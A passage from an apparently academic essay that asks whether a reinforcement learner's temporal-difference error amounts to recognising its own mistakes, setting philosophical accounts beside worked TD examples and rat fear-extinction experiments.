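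John Haugeland thought that a thinker must answer to things as well as to people. In *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), he argues that she must be committed to standards for what can and can't happen to the objects she thinks about, and refuse to tolerate results that conflict with those standards. Suppose a chess player notices early in a game that both of her bishops are on white squares. The rules make this impossible, so she looks again, retraces the moves and asks whether someone knocked the board, rather than simply revising her opinion about how bishops move.

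A TD learner updates on any reward it receives, however implausible. If its estimate for a lever is 0.5 and a faulty sensor reports a reward of 1,000,000, δ is 999,999.5 and the estimate jumps to 500,000.25 (with α = 0.5). An engineer could make the program discard any reward above some limit, but the program still wouldn't look for the fault. Bielecka and Miłkowski's controller with two speed indicators comes closer to self-evaluation because it can detect when they conflict. Haugeland would add that the controller has to care which indicator is right.

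Haugeland's requirement may be less strict about ordinary mistakes than it seems. Someone who thought her keys were in the hall accepts that she was wrong when she finds them in the kitchen. She would react very differently if she seemed to see the same keys in both places at once, and Haugeland probably requires only that she be ready to react this way.

### Habits, skills and reinforcement learners

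Victoria McGeer's account of intelligent capacities emphasises how an agent treats feedback. It develops ideas from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and Kasirzadeh and McGeer apply it to AI in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, even if it never breaks. By contrast, an ability such as tying one's shoelaces takes practice. The agent intentionally does something close to it and adjusts her behaviour in response to feedback.

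Some abilities are only habits, fixed routines that an agent can learn by drill and perform without much attention. A skill such as mountaineering requires the agent to handle conditions she has never met, so she must watch for things going wrong and judge what the feedback means for her performance. Ryle puts the difference this way: "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them".

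Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that a traditional chess program, which follows fixed rules, is more like the glass. It can lose repeatedly to the same strategy without changing. Reinforcement learning systems can have agent-based abilities because they acquire them through feedback. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call these abilities "blended" because they match neither human habits nor human skills. A musician has to keep practising, whereas a trained system can keep its ability without practice, and a developer can copy it to another machine. A simpler system may also perform almost perfectly in familiar conditions and then fail after a slight change that wouldn't trouble a person.

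They leave open whether such systems could respond to reasons. A program that improves at a game by learning from its mistakes may understand why one strategy is better than another, or it may only adjust to its rewards. They find it plausible that the difference is one of degree, and that a sufficiently adaptable system would have to represent the reasons for its actions explicitly. Such a system could explain its corrections, as a language model at least appears to do when it revises its own answer.

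Crediting reinforcement learners with agent-based abilities assumes more than it appears to. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's definition of practice requires the agent to act intentionally, and a learner's changing in response to feedback doesn't show that it acts intentionally.

Ryle's description of skill also combines learning with self-criticism, but a TD learner does the first without the second. He says that in intelligent practice each performance modifies the next, because the agent is still learning. This is true of a TD learner pressing the lever that delivers food half the time, since every press changes the estimate it brings to the next one. But Ryle also says that a skilled agent criticises her own performance, which the TD learner doesn't do. When the food fails to come, it makes the same correction whatever the reason, so an agent can go on learning indefinitely without assessing what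 it learns from.

For the same reason, greater adaptability is weak evidence of self-evaluation. A system with more varied training will cope with more varied conditions, even if it handles every error in the same mechanical way. Kasirzadeh and McGeer may be right that the most flexible skills require understanding reasons, but they offer this only as a plausible conjecture.

### Evaluation without concepts

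Several philosophers think that Davidson leaves out everything between being startled and having the concept of a false belief. In *Recipes for the Simple-Minded*, Beisecker looks for animals that can be right or wrong "by their own lights". He is answering Daniel Dennett, who argued that a thing can be right or wrong about the world only relative to the purposes for which designers or evolution made it. Beisecker's animals act on expectations and change those that events violate. He takes the standard for their errors from their own dispositions to respond, and argues that we can understand their pursuit of goals without knowing what they evolved or were designed to do.

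Beisecker says that the subject must acknowledge the standard, and whether a TD learner does so depends on what he means by "acknowledge". A learner could acknowledge the standard by revising its estimate when the outcome differs. Davidson would want it to think that the estimate had been false. If revision is enough, Beisecker has explained how an animal can be wrong by a standard of its own, but not how it could find out that it was wrong.

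Animals that repair their mistakes without prompting might seem to have recognized that they were wrong. *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors*, a post on the Brains blog, argues that a creature that makes a mistake and repairs it must have some grasp of norms. The post collects reports of animals, including orangutans at the Toronto Zoo, that respond to errors before anyone points them out.

But δ can register a slip before any feedback arrives. Suppose a learner estimates a junction's value at 0.9 because it always means to turn left there, towards a place also worth 0.9. If a wheel skids and the learner ends up on the right, in a place worth 0.2, then with no reward and γ = 1, δ is immediately 0 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. A program that turned back whenever δ was strongly negative would look as though it had noticed its mistake. Yet the update would lower the estimate for the junction, which was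 accurate for a learner that rarely skids. So if an animal corrects a slip unprompted, that is evidence that it compares what it did with something better, but it could do that without grasping a norm.

Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can act for reasons of its own, even if it lacks the concepts to apply them outside its immediate situation and needs. If she is right, we can't assume that every process without concepts is just machinery inside the animal. But we would still have to show that a particular error signal gives the animal a reason, rather than merely changing what it does.

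Proust's procedural metacognition is closer to self-evaluation. One example of the evidence is Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could sometimes choose whether to take a memory test or skip it. Passing the test earned a better treat than skipping it, but failing earned nothing. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they could tell when they remembered.

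A reinforcement learner could do the same if its states included the strength of its memory. Suppose passing is worth 1 and skipping 0.6, and the learner passes 90% of the time with a strong memory but only 40% with a weak one. Its estimates for taking the test will settle near 0.9 and 0.4, so it will take the test when its memory is strong and skip it when it is weak. The error signal trains these estimates, but the low estimate of 0.4 is what assesses today's memory, before any error has occurred. If this is evaluation without concepts, it depends on the learner's ability to tell strong memories from weak ones, and δ is only how it learned. A sceptic like Carruthers could say that even the estimate concerns only the likely reward.

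In *Supra-personal Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (2014), Shea, Boldt and colleagues distinguish implicit metacognition, which helps to control processes within one agent, from metacognition that people can report and share. They argue that sharing it helps people to act together. For example, if two lookouts disagree about whether a faint shape is a ship, they can go with whichever of them is more confident.

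The division between implicit and explicit metacognition partly supports Davidson, because reportable evaluation does seem to depend on communication. It also allows that an animal might monitor itself without being able to tell anyone. δ could at most be implicit metacognition, as Shea's argument about reward prediction errors would suggest. Classifying it that way doesn't settle whether implicit monitoring ever includes finding that one was wrong.

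### The regress and primitive normativity

If self-evaluation requires understanding, it is hard to see how it could start. An agent that judges its estimate to be too high has applied a standard, and might have applied it badly. If this judgement counted as an evaluation only once the agent had also judged that it applied the standard correctly, that second judgement would need a third, and so on without end. So for any evaluation to occur, an agent must at some point apply a standard without first judging that it has done so correctly. Ryle used a similar regress against the idea that intelligent action always starts with consulting a rule, since people can also consult rules stupidly.

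Davidson can accept this. The man with the empty pocket needs the concept of a false belief, but he doesn't have to check that he has applied it properly. The regress is a bigger problem for Davidson when he has to explain how anyone acquires such concepts. If a child had to grasp a standard before she could be sensitive to getting things right, she couldn't learn the standard by getting things right and wrong.

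Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, describes what might come before the understanding that one can be wrong. A child who has learned to count by twos by copying adults gets to 40 and says "42", and someone asks whether she should have said "43". She may be unable to explain that she is adding two, or even to understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but she will probably be puzzled and insist that 42 comes next. Ginsborg uses the term "primitive normativity" for the child's sense that her answer is appropriate to what she has said so far, which doesn't depend on her recognising a rule that it follows.

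Ginsborg compares a child who says "green" when she sees something green with a parrot that has learned to do the same. Training and natural tendencies explain what the parrot says, and Ginsborg thinks they also explain what the child says. But the child, unlike the parrot, takes her own response to be appropriate. This attitude makes room for mistakes, which a bare disposition does not. Salt that fails to dissolve hasn't done anything it ought not to have done. But someone who adds 68 and 57, forgets to carry and says "115" has failed to give the answer that she herself is disposed to regard as appropriate.

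δ has the wrong role to be even a very simple form of this sensitivity, though the two are alike in some ways. δ requires no concepts, and it compares what happens with what the learner has come to expect, so one might think of δ = 0 as the learner's way of registering that things fit. But in Ginsborg's account, the sense of appropriateness doesn't explain why the child says "42", whereas δ helps to explain how a learner comes to respond as it does. Ginsborg suggests that reinforcement may build up mechanisms in both the child and the parrot that work below awareness, but she denies that the child could base her claim about 42 on such a mechanism. So δ seems to belong to what the child and the parrot share.

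The difference shows when the rewards change. Suppose an adult starts giving a sweet for "43" and nothing for "42". A learner with α = 0.5 begins with estimates of 1 for "42" and 0 for "43". After it has tried each answer twice, its estimates are 0.25 and 0.75, and it prefers "43". A child might also say "43" to get the sweet, but she could still think that 42 comes next. The learner has no attitude to the answers, apart from these estimates, that could conflict with the reward.

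Ginsborg concedes that she can't definitively rule out that the child has only feelings, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. The child would then be a more refined version of the parrot, and the difference between her and the TD learner would be smaller. The example of the sweet counts against this view only if children really stick to the old answer when nobody approves of it any more.

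Even if δ were a case of primitive normativity, it wouldn't be a judgement that something was wrong. A child who takes "42" to be appropriate needn't think that another child who says "43" has made a mistake, since the other child might just be saying numbers at random. To call it a mistake, she would have to assume something more, such as that the other child is also counting by twos. Ginsborg has to keep the sense of appropriateness separate from the judgement that someone has made a mistake, because she uses appropriateness to explain what mistakes are and her account would otherwise be circular. She also accepts that the child must have some concept of one thing's fitting another, which she doesn't try to explain in more basic terms. On her account, then, the regress stops at something richer than a signed difference between two predictions.

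The sense of appropriateness can be wrong. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg discusses Wittgenstein's pupil, who has learned to add two but writes 1004, 1008 and 1012 after reaching 1000, and doesn't understand the teacher's objection. Ginsborg's earlier paper considers a child to whom "43" seems as appropriate after 40 as "42" does to everyone else. Ginsborg holds that the child is not entitled to claim that 43 is appropriate, but her only support for this is our intuition that 42 is the number that fits.

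Critics doubt that this position is stable. Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, examines her claim to avoid the sceptical regress, and *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* argues that she must either reduce meaning to dispositions or not reduce it at all. The same choice matters for artificial learners. If taking an answer to be appropriate is a complicated disposition, an engineer could in principle build a learner that had it, perhaps one that kept its own view of what comes next while it answered "43" for the reward. If the attitude is more than a disposition, even that learner might lack it, and we couldn't tell from its behaviour.

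## What a temporal-difference error can and cannot detect

The four views disagree partly about what δ responds to, which mathematics can settle. The error δ can be large when an estimate is exactly right, and it can stay at zero forever when the estimate is badly wrong. It would be more natural to say that the learner detects its own misrepresentations if δ were zero exactly when the estimate was correct. It is harder to say whether these mismatches stop δ from being a judgement of mistake, because people also miss their own mistakes and sometimes doubt themselves when they are right.

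### Three measures of error

Take an estimate to be correct, as before, when it equals the state's true value, v(s). The value error is the true value minus the estimate:

e(s) = v(s) − V(s)

The learner can't do this subtraction because it doesn't have v(s). Instead, it computes the TD error, δ, from the single reward and next state it observes. The Bellman error, b(s), is the average δ for a state over all possible rewards and next states, weighted by their probability, so it doesn't depend on which ones the learner happens to observe.

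Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how the Bellman error depends on the value error. The true values fit together, because v(s) is the average of r + γv(s′). If we write each estimate in the formula for δ as v − e and take the average, the rewards and the true values cancel. What remains is:

b(s) = e(s) − γ × (average of e(s′))

So the Bellman error is the error in this state's estimate minus the discounted error in the next state's estimate. In the light and tone example, the estimates after trial 3 were 0.5 and 0.875. If the food was going to keep coming, both true values were 1, so the estimates were too low by 0.5 and 0.125. The difference, 0.375, is the δ that the learner computed on its next step from light to tone. This δ was smaller than the error in V(light) because V(tone) was also too low.

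### A correct estimate with an error on every trial

Suppose a lever pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. The correct estimate of its value, 0.5, has a value error of 0. Its Bellman error is also 0, because the TD errors, +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss, average to 0.

The TD errors still make the estimate less accurate. With a constant learning rate of α = 0.5, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.5, with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.29. A smaller α of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.11. The fluctuation dies out only if α shrinks as the learner gains experience. If α is 1/n on the nth press, the estimate is the plain average of the rewards so far, which converges on 0.5. But then the learner is slow to adjust to a change. If the lever starts giving a reward every time after 1,000 presses, the next δ of 0.5 will raise the estimate by only about 0.0005.

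A learner that prefers estimates that keep δ small can arrive at the wrong values, as an example from Sutton and Barto shows. From state A, the learner moves to B or C with equal probability and receives no reward. It then always receives a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C, and the episode ends. With γ = 1, the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

| Estimates for A, B and C | δ on leaving A | δ on leaving B or C | Average of δ² |
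| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 1, 0 (all correct) | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 (B and C wrong) | +0.25 or −0.25 | +0.25 or −0.25 | 0.0625 |

The wrong estimates have half the average squared TD error of the correct ones, because they spread the effect of the coin toss over two steps. Ordinary TD learning avoids them because it doesn't minimize this error. It changes only the earlier of the two estimates it compares, so a V(B) of 0.75 produces a δ of +0.25 when the learner leaves B, and repeated visits raise V(B) to 1.

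### Wrong estimates that agree with each other

Suppose a robot goes round a loop of rooms forever and never receives a reward, so the true value of every room is 0. If γ = 1 and every estimate starts at 5, each estimate equals the next. The error is therefore δ = 0 + 5 − 5 = 0 at every step, and the estimates stay at 5.

With γ = 0.9, the robot does get an error: δ = 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Later rewards now count for less, so an estimate of 5 in every room would be right only if the robot received a reward of 0.5 at every step, and it receives none. The correction is slow, though. If the loop is a single room that leads back to itself and α is 0.5, each update lowers the estimate by 5%, so the estimate takes 45 updates to fall below 0.5.

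If every value estimate is wrong by the same amount, c, the errors in successive states partly cancel, and the Bellman error is only (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, estimates that are all wrong by 100 have a Bellman error of 1. Fujimoto and colleagues compare these with estimates that are too high or too low by 1, at random, in each state. The average size of the Bellman error is again 1, although the first set of estimates is a hundred times as wrong. They prove that when γ is 0.99 and the average size of the Bellman error is 1, the average size of the value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

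They also looked for the problem in standard benchmark tasks, training neural networks to estimate the values of a fixed policy from a million recorded steps. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. Another, which resembles TD learning, moved each estimate toward a temporarily fixed target. The first method ended with a lower Bellman error but a higher value error. It can shrink the gap between two estimates by moving either one, including the one closer to the truth.

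### An action the learner gives up

The robot in the loop at least keeps visiting the rooms it is wrong about, but a learner that chooses its own actions may stop collecting the evidence it needs. Suppose a learner has two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.4. The right lever gives a reward of 1 on 80% of presses and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 0.8. The learner always presses the lever with the higher estimated value. Both estimates start at 0.6, and α is 0.5.

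The learner happens to press the right lever first and gets nothing. Its estimate for the right lever falls to 0.3, so it switches to the left lever, whose estimate falls to 0.5, then 0.45, and gradually approaches 0.4. Because the left lever's estimate never falls below 0.3, the learner never tries the right lever again. Soon every δ it computes is close to 0, but its estimate for the right lever is still 0.5 too low, and no further error will correct it.

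A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest often gets stuck on a worse one. Sutton and Barto tested such a learner on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions, and it found the best action in only about a third of them. In the others, its first tries at the best action were disappointing and it never went back. Learners that sometimes chose at random did better in the long run, although one that did so on a tenth of its steps could never take the best action more than 91% of the time.

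A learner that works from recorded data can have the same problem without choosing anything. Fujimoto and colleagues describe two states in a world where every reward is 0, so the correct value of each state is 0. The record contains the step from the first state to the second, but nothing about what follows. If γ is 0.9 and the estimates are 9 and 10, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Any other pair in the same proportion also makes δ 0, so estimates that fit the record perfectly can be wrong by any amount.

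### Two worlds with the same data

More data would fix the estimates for the abandoned lever and the incomplete record, but it doesn't always help. Sutton and Barto describe two simple worlds that produce the same experience. The first has a single state, which gives a reward of 0 or 2 at random on each step. The second has two states, one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 2, and after each step the learner is equally likely to stay or switch. The two states look identical to the learner, so it can keep only one estimate for both. In either world, it receives only an endless random series of 0s and 2s.

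Let γ = 0, so that only the next reward counts. The best single estimate is 1 in both worlds, and the learner can find it by averaging the rewards. In the first world the true value is 1, so the mean squared value error is 0. In the second, the true values are 0 and 2, so the estimate is wrong by 1 in each state and the mean squared value error is 1. Both worlds produce the same data, so no learner could tell from the data whether its error is 0 or 1.

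The learner can measure the average squared distance between the rewards and its estimate, which is 1 in both worlds. This total is the squared value error plus the variance of the rewards around the true values. It is all variance in the first world and all value error in the second. The variance doesn't depend on the estimate, so the learner minimises the value error by minimising the total, even though it can't find out how large that error is.

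The Bellman error is worse in this respect. In another of Sutton and Barto's pairs of worlds, the data are again identical, but estimates of 0 everywhere give a mean squared Bellman error of 0 in one world and 2/3 in the other. The estimates that minimise this error also differ between the two worlds, so the learner can't tell from the data which estimates to aim for. The table covers the case where different states may look alike to the learner.

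| Average squared | Can experience reveal its size? | Can experience reveal which estimates minimise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value error | No | Yes |
| Bellman error | No | No |
| TD error | Yes | Yes, but they may be the wrong estimates |

If the learner can tell all the states apart and visits them often enough, it can learn all three. It can average the δs for a state to find the Bellman error, or average the total rewards that followed the state to find the true value.

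It is debatable whether the estimate of 1 is a misrepresentation in the second world. The estimate is wrong at every step if it stands for the value of the particular state the learner is in, but exactly right if it stands for the average value of situations that look like this one. We can't determine from the mathematics which of these it stands for.

### When the estimates converge and when they diverge

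Despite all this, TD learning often works, and its estimates have been proved to converge on the true values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The learner must store a separate estimate for every state, follow a fixed policy, and visit every state again and again. Either γ must be below 1 or every episode must end. Finally, α must shrink at a suitable rate. Its values must add up to infinity, so that the learner can overcome any bad start, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the fluctuations die out. The rule α = 1/n meets both requirements.

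Each of the four cases breaks one of these conditions. The estimate for the coin-toss lever keeps fluctuating if α stays constant. The loop has no end, and γ is 1. In another case the learner stops visiting the right lever, and in another it has only one estimate for two states that look alike. When all the conditions hold, updating the estimates with δ makes them converge to the correct values, although δ keeps fluctuating where rewards are random.

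In large problems, a learner can't store a separate value estimate for every state. It describes each state by a list of features and computes the estimate from those features and a set of adjustable weights, so adjusting the weights for one state also changes the estimates for others. If the estimate is a weighted sum of the features and the learner trains on its own behaviour, TD learning still converges, but not always on the best estimates the weights allow. The mean squared value error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the lowest possible, which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99.

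The estimates can also grow without limit. Suppose the estimates for two states are w and 2w, where w is a single learned weight, and the first state leads to the second with no reward. If w is 10 and γ is 0.9, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. With α = 0.1, w rises to 10.8. This also raises the second estimate to 21.6, so the next δ is larger, at 8.64. If the learner keeps training on this one step, w will pass 100 after 30 updates, even if there is no reward anywhere, so that both true values are 0. Here δ correctly registers a discrepancy each time, but each update moves both estimates further from 0.

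w can't keep growing if the learner also trains on what happens after the second state, because the missing reward would then bring w down. Estimates can diverge when a learner combines shared weights, bootstrapping, and training on steps that don't match the behaviour it is evaluating. Researchers developed gradient TD methods to deal with this, and *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) mentions versions for linear and nonlinear estimates. These methods reduce the projected Bellman error, which is roughly the part of the Bellman error that the weights can express. In a well-known test problem on which ordinary TD learning diverges, one of these methods brought the projected Bellman error close to 0, but its value error was still almost 2 after 1,000 steps, even though every true value is 0.

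### Whether fallible evidence is enough

In the right conditions, then, δ is evidence of a value error. Someone who thinks δ is a judgement of mistake can accept this and argue that such evidence is enough, even though it is fallible. A man who finds his pocket empty can judge that he was wrong to think he had a coin, even though it may have slipped into the lining. If such judgements required infallible evidence, nobody would ever have judged themselves mistaken.

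This is a good reply to most of the cases, because missing a mistake for lack of evidence doesn't show that an agent can't recognise mistakes. Someone who has one bad meal at an excellent restaurant and never returns will stay wrong about it, like the learner with the two levers, but we don't conclude that she is incapable of self-criticism. In the two worlds with the same data, even a brilliant statistician would do no better than the learner.

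The coin-toss lever is more of a problem, because the learner has enough evidence and δ doesn't reflect it. Compare it with a second lever that always pays 1. If the estimate for each is 0.5 and both pay on the next press, δ is 0.5 and the correction is the same for both, even though the estimate for the coin-toss lever was right and the other was too low by 0.5. After a single press, a person couldn't tell the levers apart either, but she could suspend judgement. After 20 presses, she could say that the first estimate was fine and the second was a mistake. δ never reflects this difference, however much evidence comes in, so it doesn't look like a judgement of mistake.

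A defender might answer that the learning process distinguishes noise from mistakes even though no single δ does. The second lever's errors are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, all with the same sign, and they move the estimate toward 1. The first lever's errors differ in sign and cancel out over time. So the learner does respond differently to noise and to mistakes over many trials.

That is true, but the prevailing wind also shapes a sand dune, while the effects of stray gusts cancel, and the dune doesn't assess the wind. The learner seems to lack anything that differs according to whether its errors have mostly cancelled or mostly agreed. The estimate alone isn't enough, because an estimate of 0.75 might come from one lucky press or from a thousand presses of a lever that gives a reward three times in four.

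### Telling noise from ignorance

A learner can store this information by estimating its own uncertainty. For the coin-toss lever, it needs two extra numbers, the standard deviation of the rewards and the number of rewards so far. The standard deviation measures noise in the world, and it stays at 0.5 because practice doesn't make a fair coin more predictable. Dividing it by the square root of the number of presses gives the learner's uncertainty about the average reward, which more data can reduce. This uncertainty is 0.25 after 4 presses, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000.

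Suppose the learner has settled on 0.5 after 10,000 presses. A single δ of 0.5 is no reason to think the estimate is wrong, since every press produces an error of that size. If δ averages 0.3 over the next 100 presses, that is six times the 0.05 expected from chance, so the estimate is almost certainly too low for the lever as it is now. The same information would help the learner that gave up on the right lever. It had pressed that lever only once, so its uncertainty was high, and a rule that favours uncertain actions would have sent it back to try again.

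Counting past trials doesn't help in the endless loop. With γ = 1, the robot would have seen millions of errors, all exactly 0, and would be very confident in its estimate of 5. A better method is to train several learners from different starting points and compare their estimates. If three learners start with estimates of 5, 2 and −1 in every room, they will keep those estimates forever, and each will compute a δ of 0. Like Bielecka and Miłkowski's controller with two speed indicators, a system that compared the three could detect that they can't all be right, but not which are wrong.

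Neither method can tell noise from ignorance in the two worlds, because both worlds produce the same data. After enough steps, the learner in the second world would attribute all its errors to chance, even though an observer who could tell the two states apart would predict every reward exactly. What counts as noise for a learner therefore depends on which states it can distinguish. If the data are the same whether or not it has confused two states, it cannot detect the confusion from any statistic computed from the rewards.

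A learner can also adjust its learning rate based on its recent corrections. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) uses a method that gives every weight its own learning rate, α. If recent updates to a weight have all gone in the same direction, one larger step would have been more efficient, so α increases. If they show no pattern, the steps have probably been too large, and α decreases. α would shrink for the coin-toss lever and grow for a lever whose estimate was much too low. The dune lacks this kind of internal difference. The difference answers the objection that the learner treats noise and mistakes alike, but it wouldn't satisfy Davidson, since a system can raise and lower its learning rate without having the concept that an estimate can be false.

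### Accurate predictions that are useless

Even a perfect detector of inaccuracy would not show whether a prediction is useful to an agent. Kearney and colleagues study predictions of signals other than reward, which an agent can learn by the same TD method. In their first example, a signal switches between 0 and 1, and two predictors estimate its discounted future total. One rises before the signal does. The other repeats the signal's last value, so it rises and falls too late. The late predictor has the lower overall error. If the signal marked collisions, though, an agent could not use that predictor to avoid them.

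They admit that this example is contrived, so they also tested the idea in Minecraft. An agent moved around a square pen, 30 blocks on each side, and received 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view and a signal for whether it was touching anything. It learned to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version of the predictor used the visual input. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could only follow what the agent had just felt. It predicted a wall only when the agent was already touching one. Over 250,000 steps, this second version accumulated less error, as measured by a running estimate of the projected Bellman error.

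The difference became clear when the agent used these predictions to learn to predict whether it would touch a wall if it turned left or right. The new predictions matched the pen fairly well when they were built on the visual version. When they were built on the other version, the agent predicted a wall on its right as it approached a wall, before it had turned, and kept predicting a wall on its left as it turned away. Yet the measured errors of both sets of new predictions grew at about the same rate.

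In the first example, the late predictor is closer to the truth on average but still useless, which shows that a predictor can be more accurate without being useful. The earlier lever example showed the reverse, since the agent's estimates were inaccurate but still led it to choose the better lever every time. The Minecraft example instead shows that the error measure can fail to reveal a bad predictor, because the predictor with the constant input is a poor guide to where the walls are.

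Kearney and colleagues propose judging a prediction by both its error and how the agent learned it. Their score divides the size of each weight by its learning rate, so it is high when the agent relies heavily on a feature and has stopped revising its weight. In Minecraft, the score separated the two touch predictors, which neither the error measure nor the learning rates alone had done. But the score measures whether the inputs are relevant to the prediction, and a prediction with excellent inputs can still be about something the agent never needs to know.

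## How a wrong value can lead to the revision of a representation

In most of the examples so far, the learner had a fixed set of states, and δ could change only the number stored with each. But a learner can also divide the world into states badly, and a bad value may be the first sign of this. Since δ is a single number about value, something else has to direct the correction to the states.

### Two mushrooms stored as one

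Suppose two kinds of mushroom grow in a wood in equal numbers. One kind is nourishing (a reward of 1) and the other is toxic (−1). Their caps look the same, but the nourishing kind has white gills underneath and the toxic kind has yellow gills. A learner that looks only at the caps stores both kinds as one state with one estimate, V(mushroom). Let α = 0.5, with the estimate starting at 0 and each meal ending the episode.

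| Gills | Reward | δ | V(mushroom) afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| Yellow | −1 | −0.75 | −0.625 |
| White | 1 | 1.625 | 0.1875 |

The estimate keeps swinging around 0, the correct average, so no other single value would be more accurate. Even an estimate of exactly 0 would leave the learner no better off than if it never ate a mushroom. With a separate state for each kind, its estimates would approach 1 and −1. It could then eat only the white-gilled mushrooms and earn an average of 0.5 per mushroom it finds.

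A large δ could mean that the estimate is wrong, that the world is random, or that the state lumps together situations the learner should keep apart. The ordinary TD rule doesn't distinguish between these causes. It changes the estimate every time, which won't help if the problem is how the state is represented.

As in the two worlds with the same data, the learner can't tell from the rewards alone that it needs to divide the state, since rewards of 1 or −1 chosen by a fair coin would form a similar series. But here the colour of the gills, which the learner could look at, predicts the outcome. The learner therefore has to relate its errors to something else it perceives or remembers.

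### Features that the value error trains

Deep networks do this without keeping a list of states. Their early layers turn the raw input into features, and the last layer computes a value from those features. Training uses δ to adjust both the early layers and the last one. *Representation learning with reward prediction errors* (Alexander and Gershman, 2021) sets out the two rules for a simple case. The weight on a feature changes in proportion to δ times the feature's activity, and the activity changes in proportion to δ times the weight.

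Suppose one unit in the network responds slightly to gills. Its activity is u for white gills and −u for yellow gills, and the value estimate is w times that activity. Let u and w both start at 0.1, with α = 0.5 again. The first mushroom has white gills, so the estimate is 0.01 and δ is 0.99, and both u and w rise to about 0.15. The second has yellow gills, so the estimate is −0.02 and δ is −0.98. The error and the input from the gills are both negative, so their product is positive, and u and w rise again, to about 0.22.

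Errors of opposite sign cancel out in a single estimate for all mushrooms, but they push the gill unit in the same direction. After seven mushrooms, in any order, the network's value is 0.93 for white gills and −0.93 for yellow gills.

This is a clear case of a value error revising how a learner represents its surroundings, but the learner needs more than δ to make the revision. It finds the right direction for the change by multiplying δ by the colour of the gills and by a weight it already has. If u and w both started at exactly 0, neither would ever change. If the nourishing mushrooms happened to grow beside moss that week, a unit for moss would improve in the same way, and δ could shrink to almost nothing while the learner relied on the moss.

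The example helps the case for extending Buckner's theory to reinforcement learning. The unit begins with a faint response to gills and is learning to distinguish the two kinds of mushroom, so error correction seems to give it something to be wrong about. But it still comes to track only a difference in reward, as with the dog that gets the same treat for a duck and a decoy.

Alexander and Gershman doubt that the brain learns its features by passing errors back through many layers, because networks that do so need prolonged training, whereas the brain's representation of a task can change quickly. In their alternative, each unit adjusts using only δ and its own activity. A unit has a preferred input and responds less to inputs further from it. A positive δ moves the preferred input toward the current one and makes the unit less selective, and a negative δ does the opposite.

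In a simulation of an agent looking for a reward in a small grid, the units gathered around the reward. Place cells in the rat hippocampus, which fire at particular locations, also cluster around goals. The match is only partial, because the simulated units also became more selective near the reward, which researchers haven't observed in place cells.

A second simulation is harder to describe as correcting a mistake. The model had to sort numbers into two categories, above and below a boundary. It made most of its mistakes near the boundary, and the resulting negative errors drove the units away from it, toward the extremes. An agent trying to fix its categories would presumably look more closely at the cases it kept getting wrong. Alexander and Gershman obtained something like this by reversing the sign of δ for half the units, many of which then gathered along the boundary. They cite evidence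 that some dopamine neurons do carry errors with a reversed sign, but they acknowledge that enough units with fixed positions could also solve the task. The simulations therefore show that δ can rearrange a representation, but not that the new arrangement is more accurate.

### Splitting a state

A learner could also respond to persistent errors by adding a new state. The main evidence that animals do this comes from extinction. An experimenter teaches a rat that a tone predicts a shock, then plays the tone without the shock until the rat no longer fears it. An ordinary TD learner would return its estimate for the tone to what it was before training, erasing what it had learned. But the rat's fear often comes back, whether over time (spontaneous recovery), after a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the rat returns to the place where it learned the fear (renewal).

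*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish and colleagues, 2007) presents a TD model that could accommodate these effects. In models of this kind, the learner treats persistently large errors as a sign that it is in a new state and forms a separate estimate for that state. It keeps its estimate for the old state, so the fear returns when the animal takes itself to be in the old state again.

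In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested a prediction of this idea. If large errors make an animal create a new state, smaller or rarer errors should make it correct the old one instead, and the fear should not return. They gave rats three pairings of a tone with a foot shock. The next day, every rat heard the tone 24 times. One group received no more shocks. A second received five at increasingly long intervals, so that the shocks tapered off, and a third received five at increasingly short intervals. No group received a shock on the last nine tones. The experimenters then measured how much of each tone the rats spent frozen in fear, either 30 days later or after two reminder shocks.

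| Group | Tones with a shock | Freezing at the end of extinction, then 30 days later | Freezing at the end of extinction, then after reminder shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
| Reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

The fear came back much less in the gradual group than in the other two. The number of shocks can't explain this, since the reverse group received just as many. The groups were small (8 to 16 rats each), and the experimenters inferred the size of the prediction errors from the shock schedule rather than measuring them. Still, the result is impressive for the theory, because it is odd that a rat given more shocks during extinction should be less afraid a month later.

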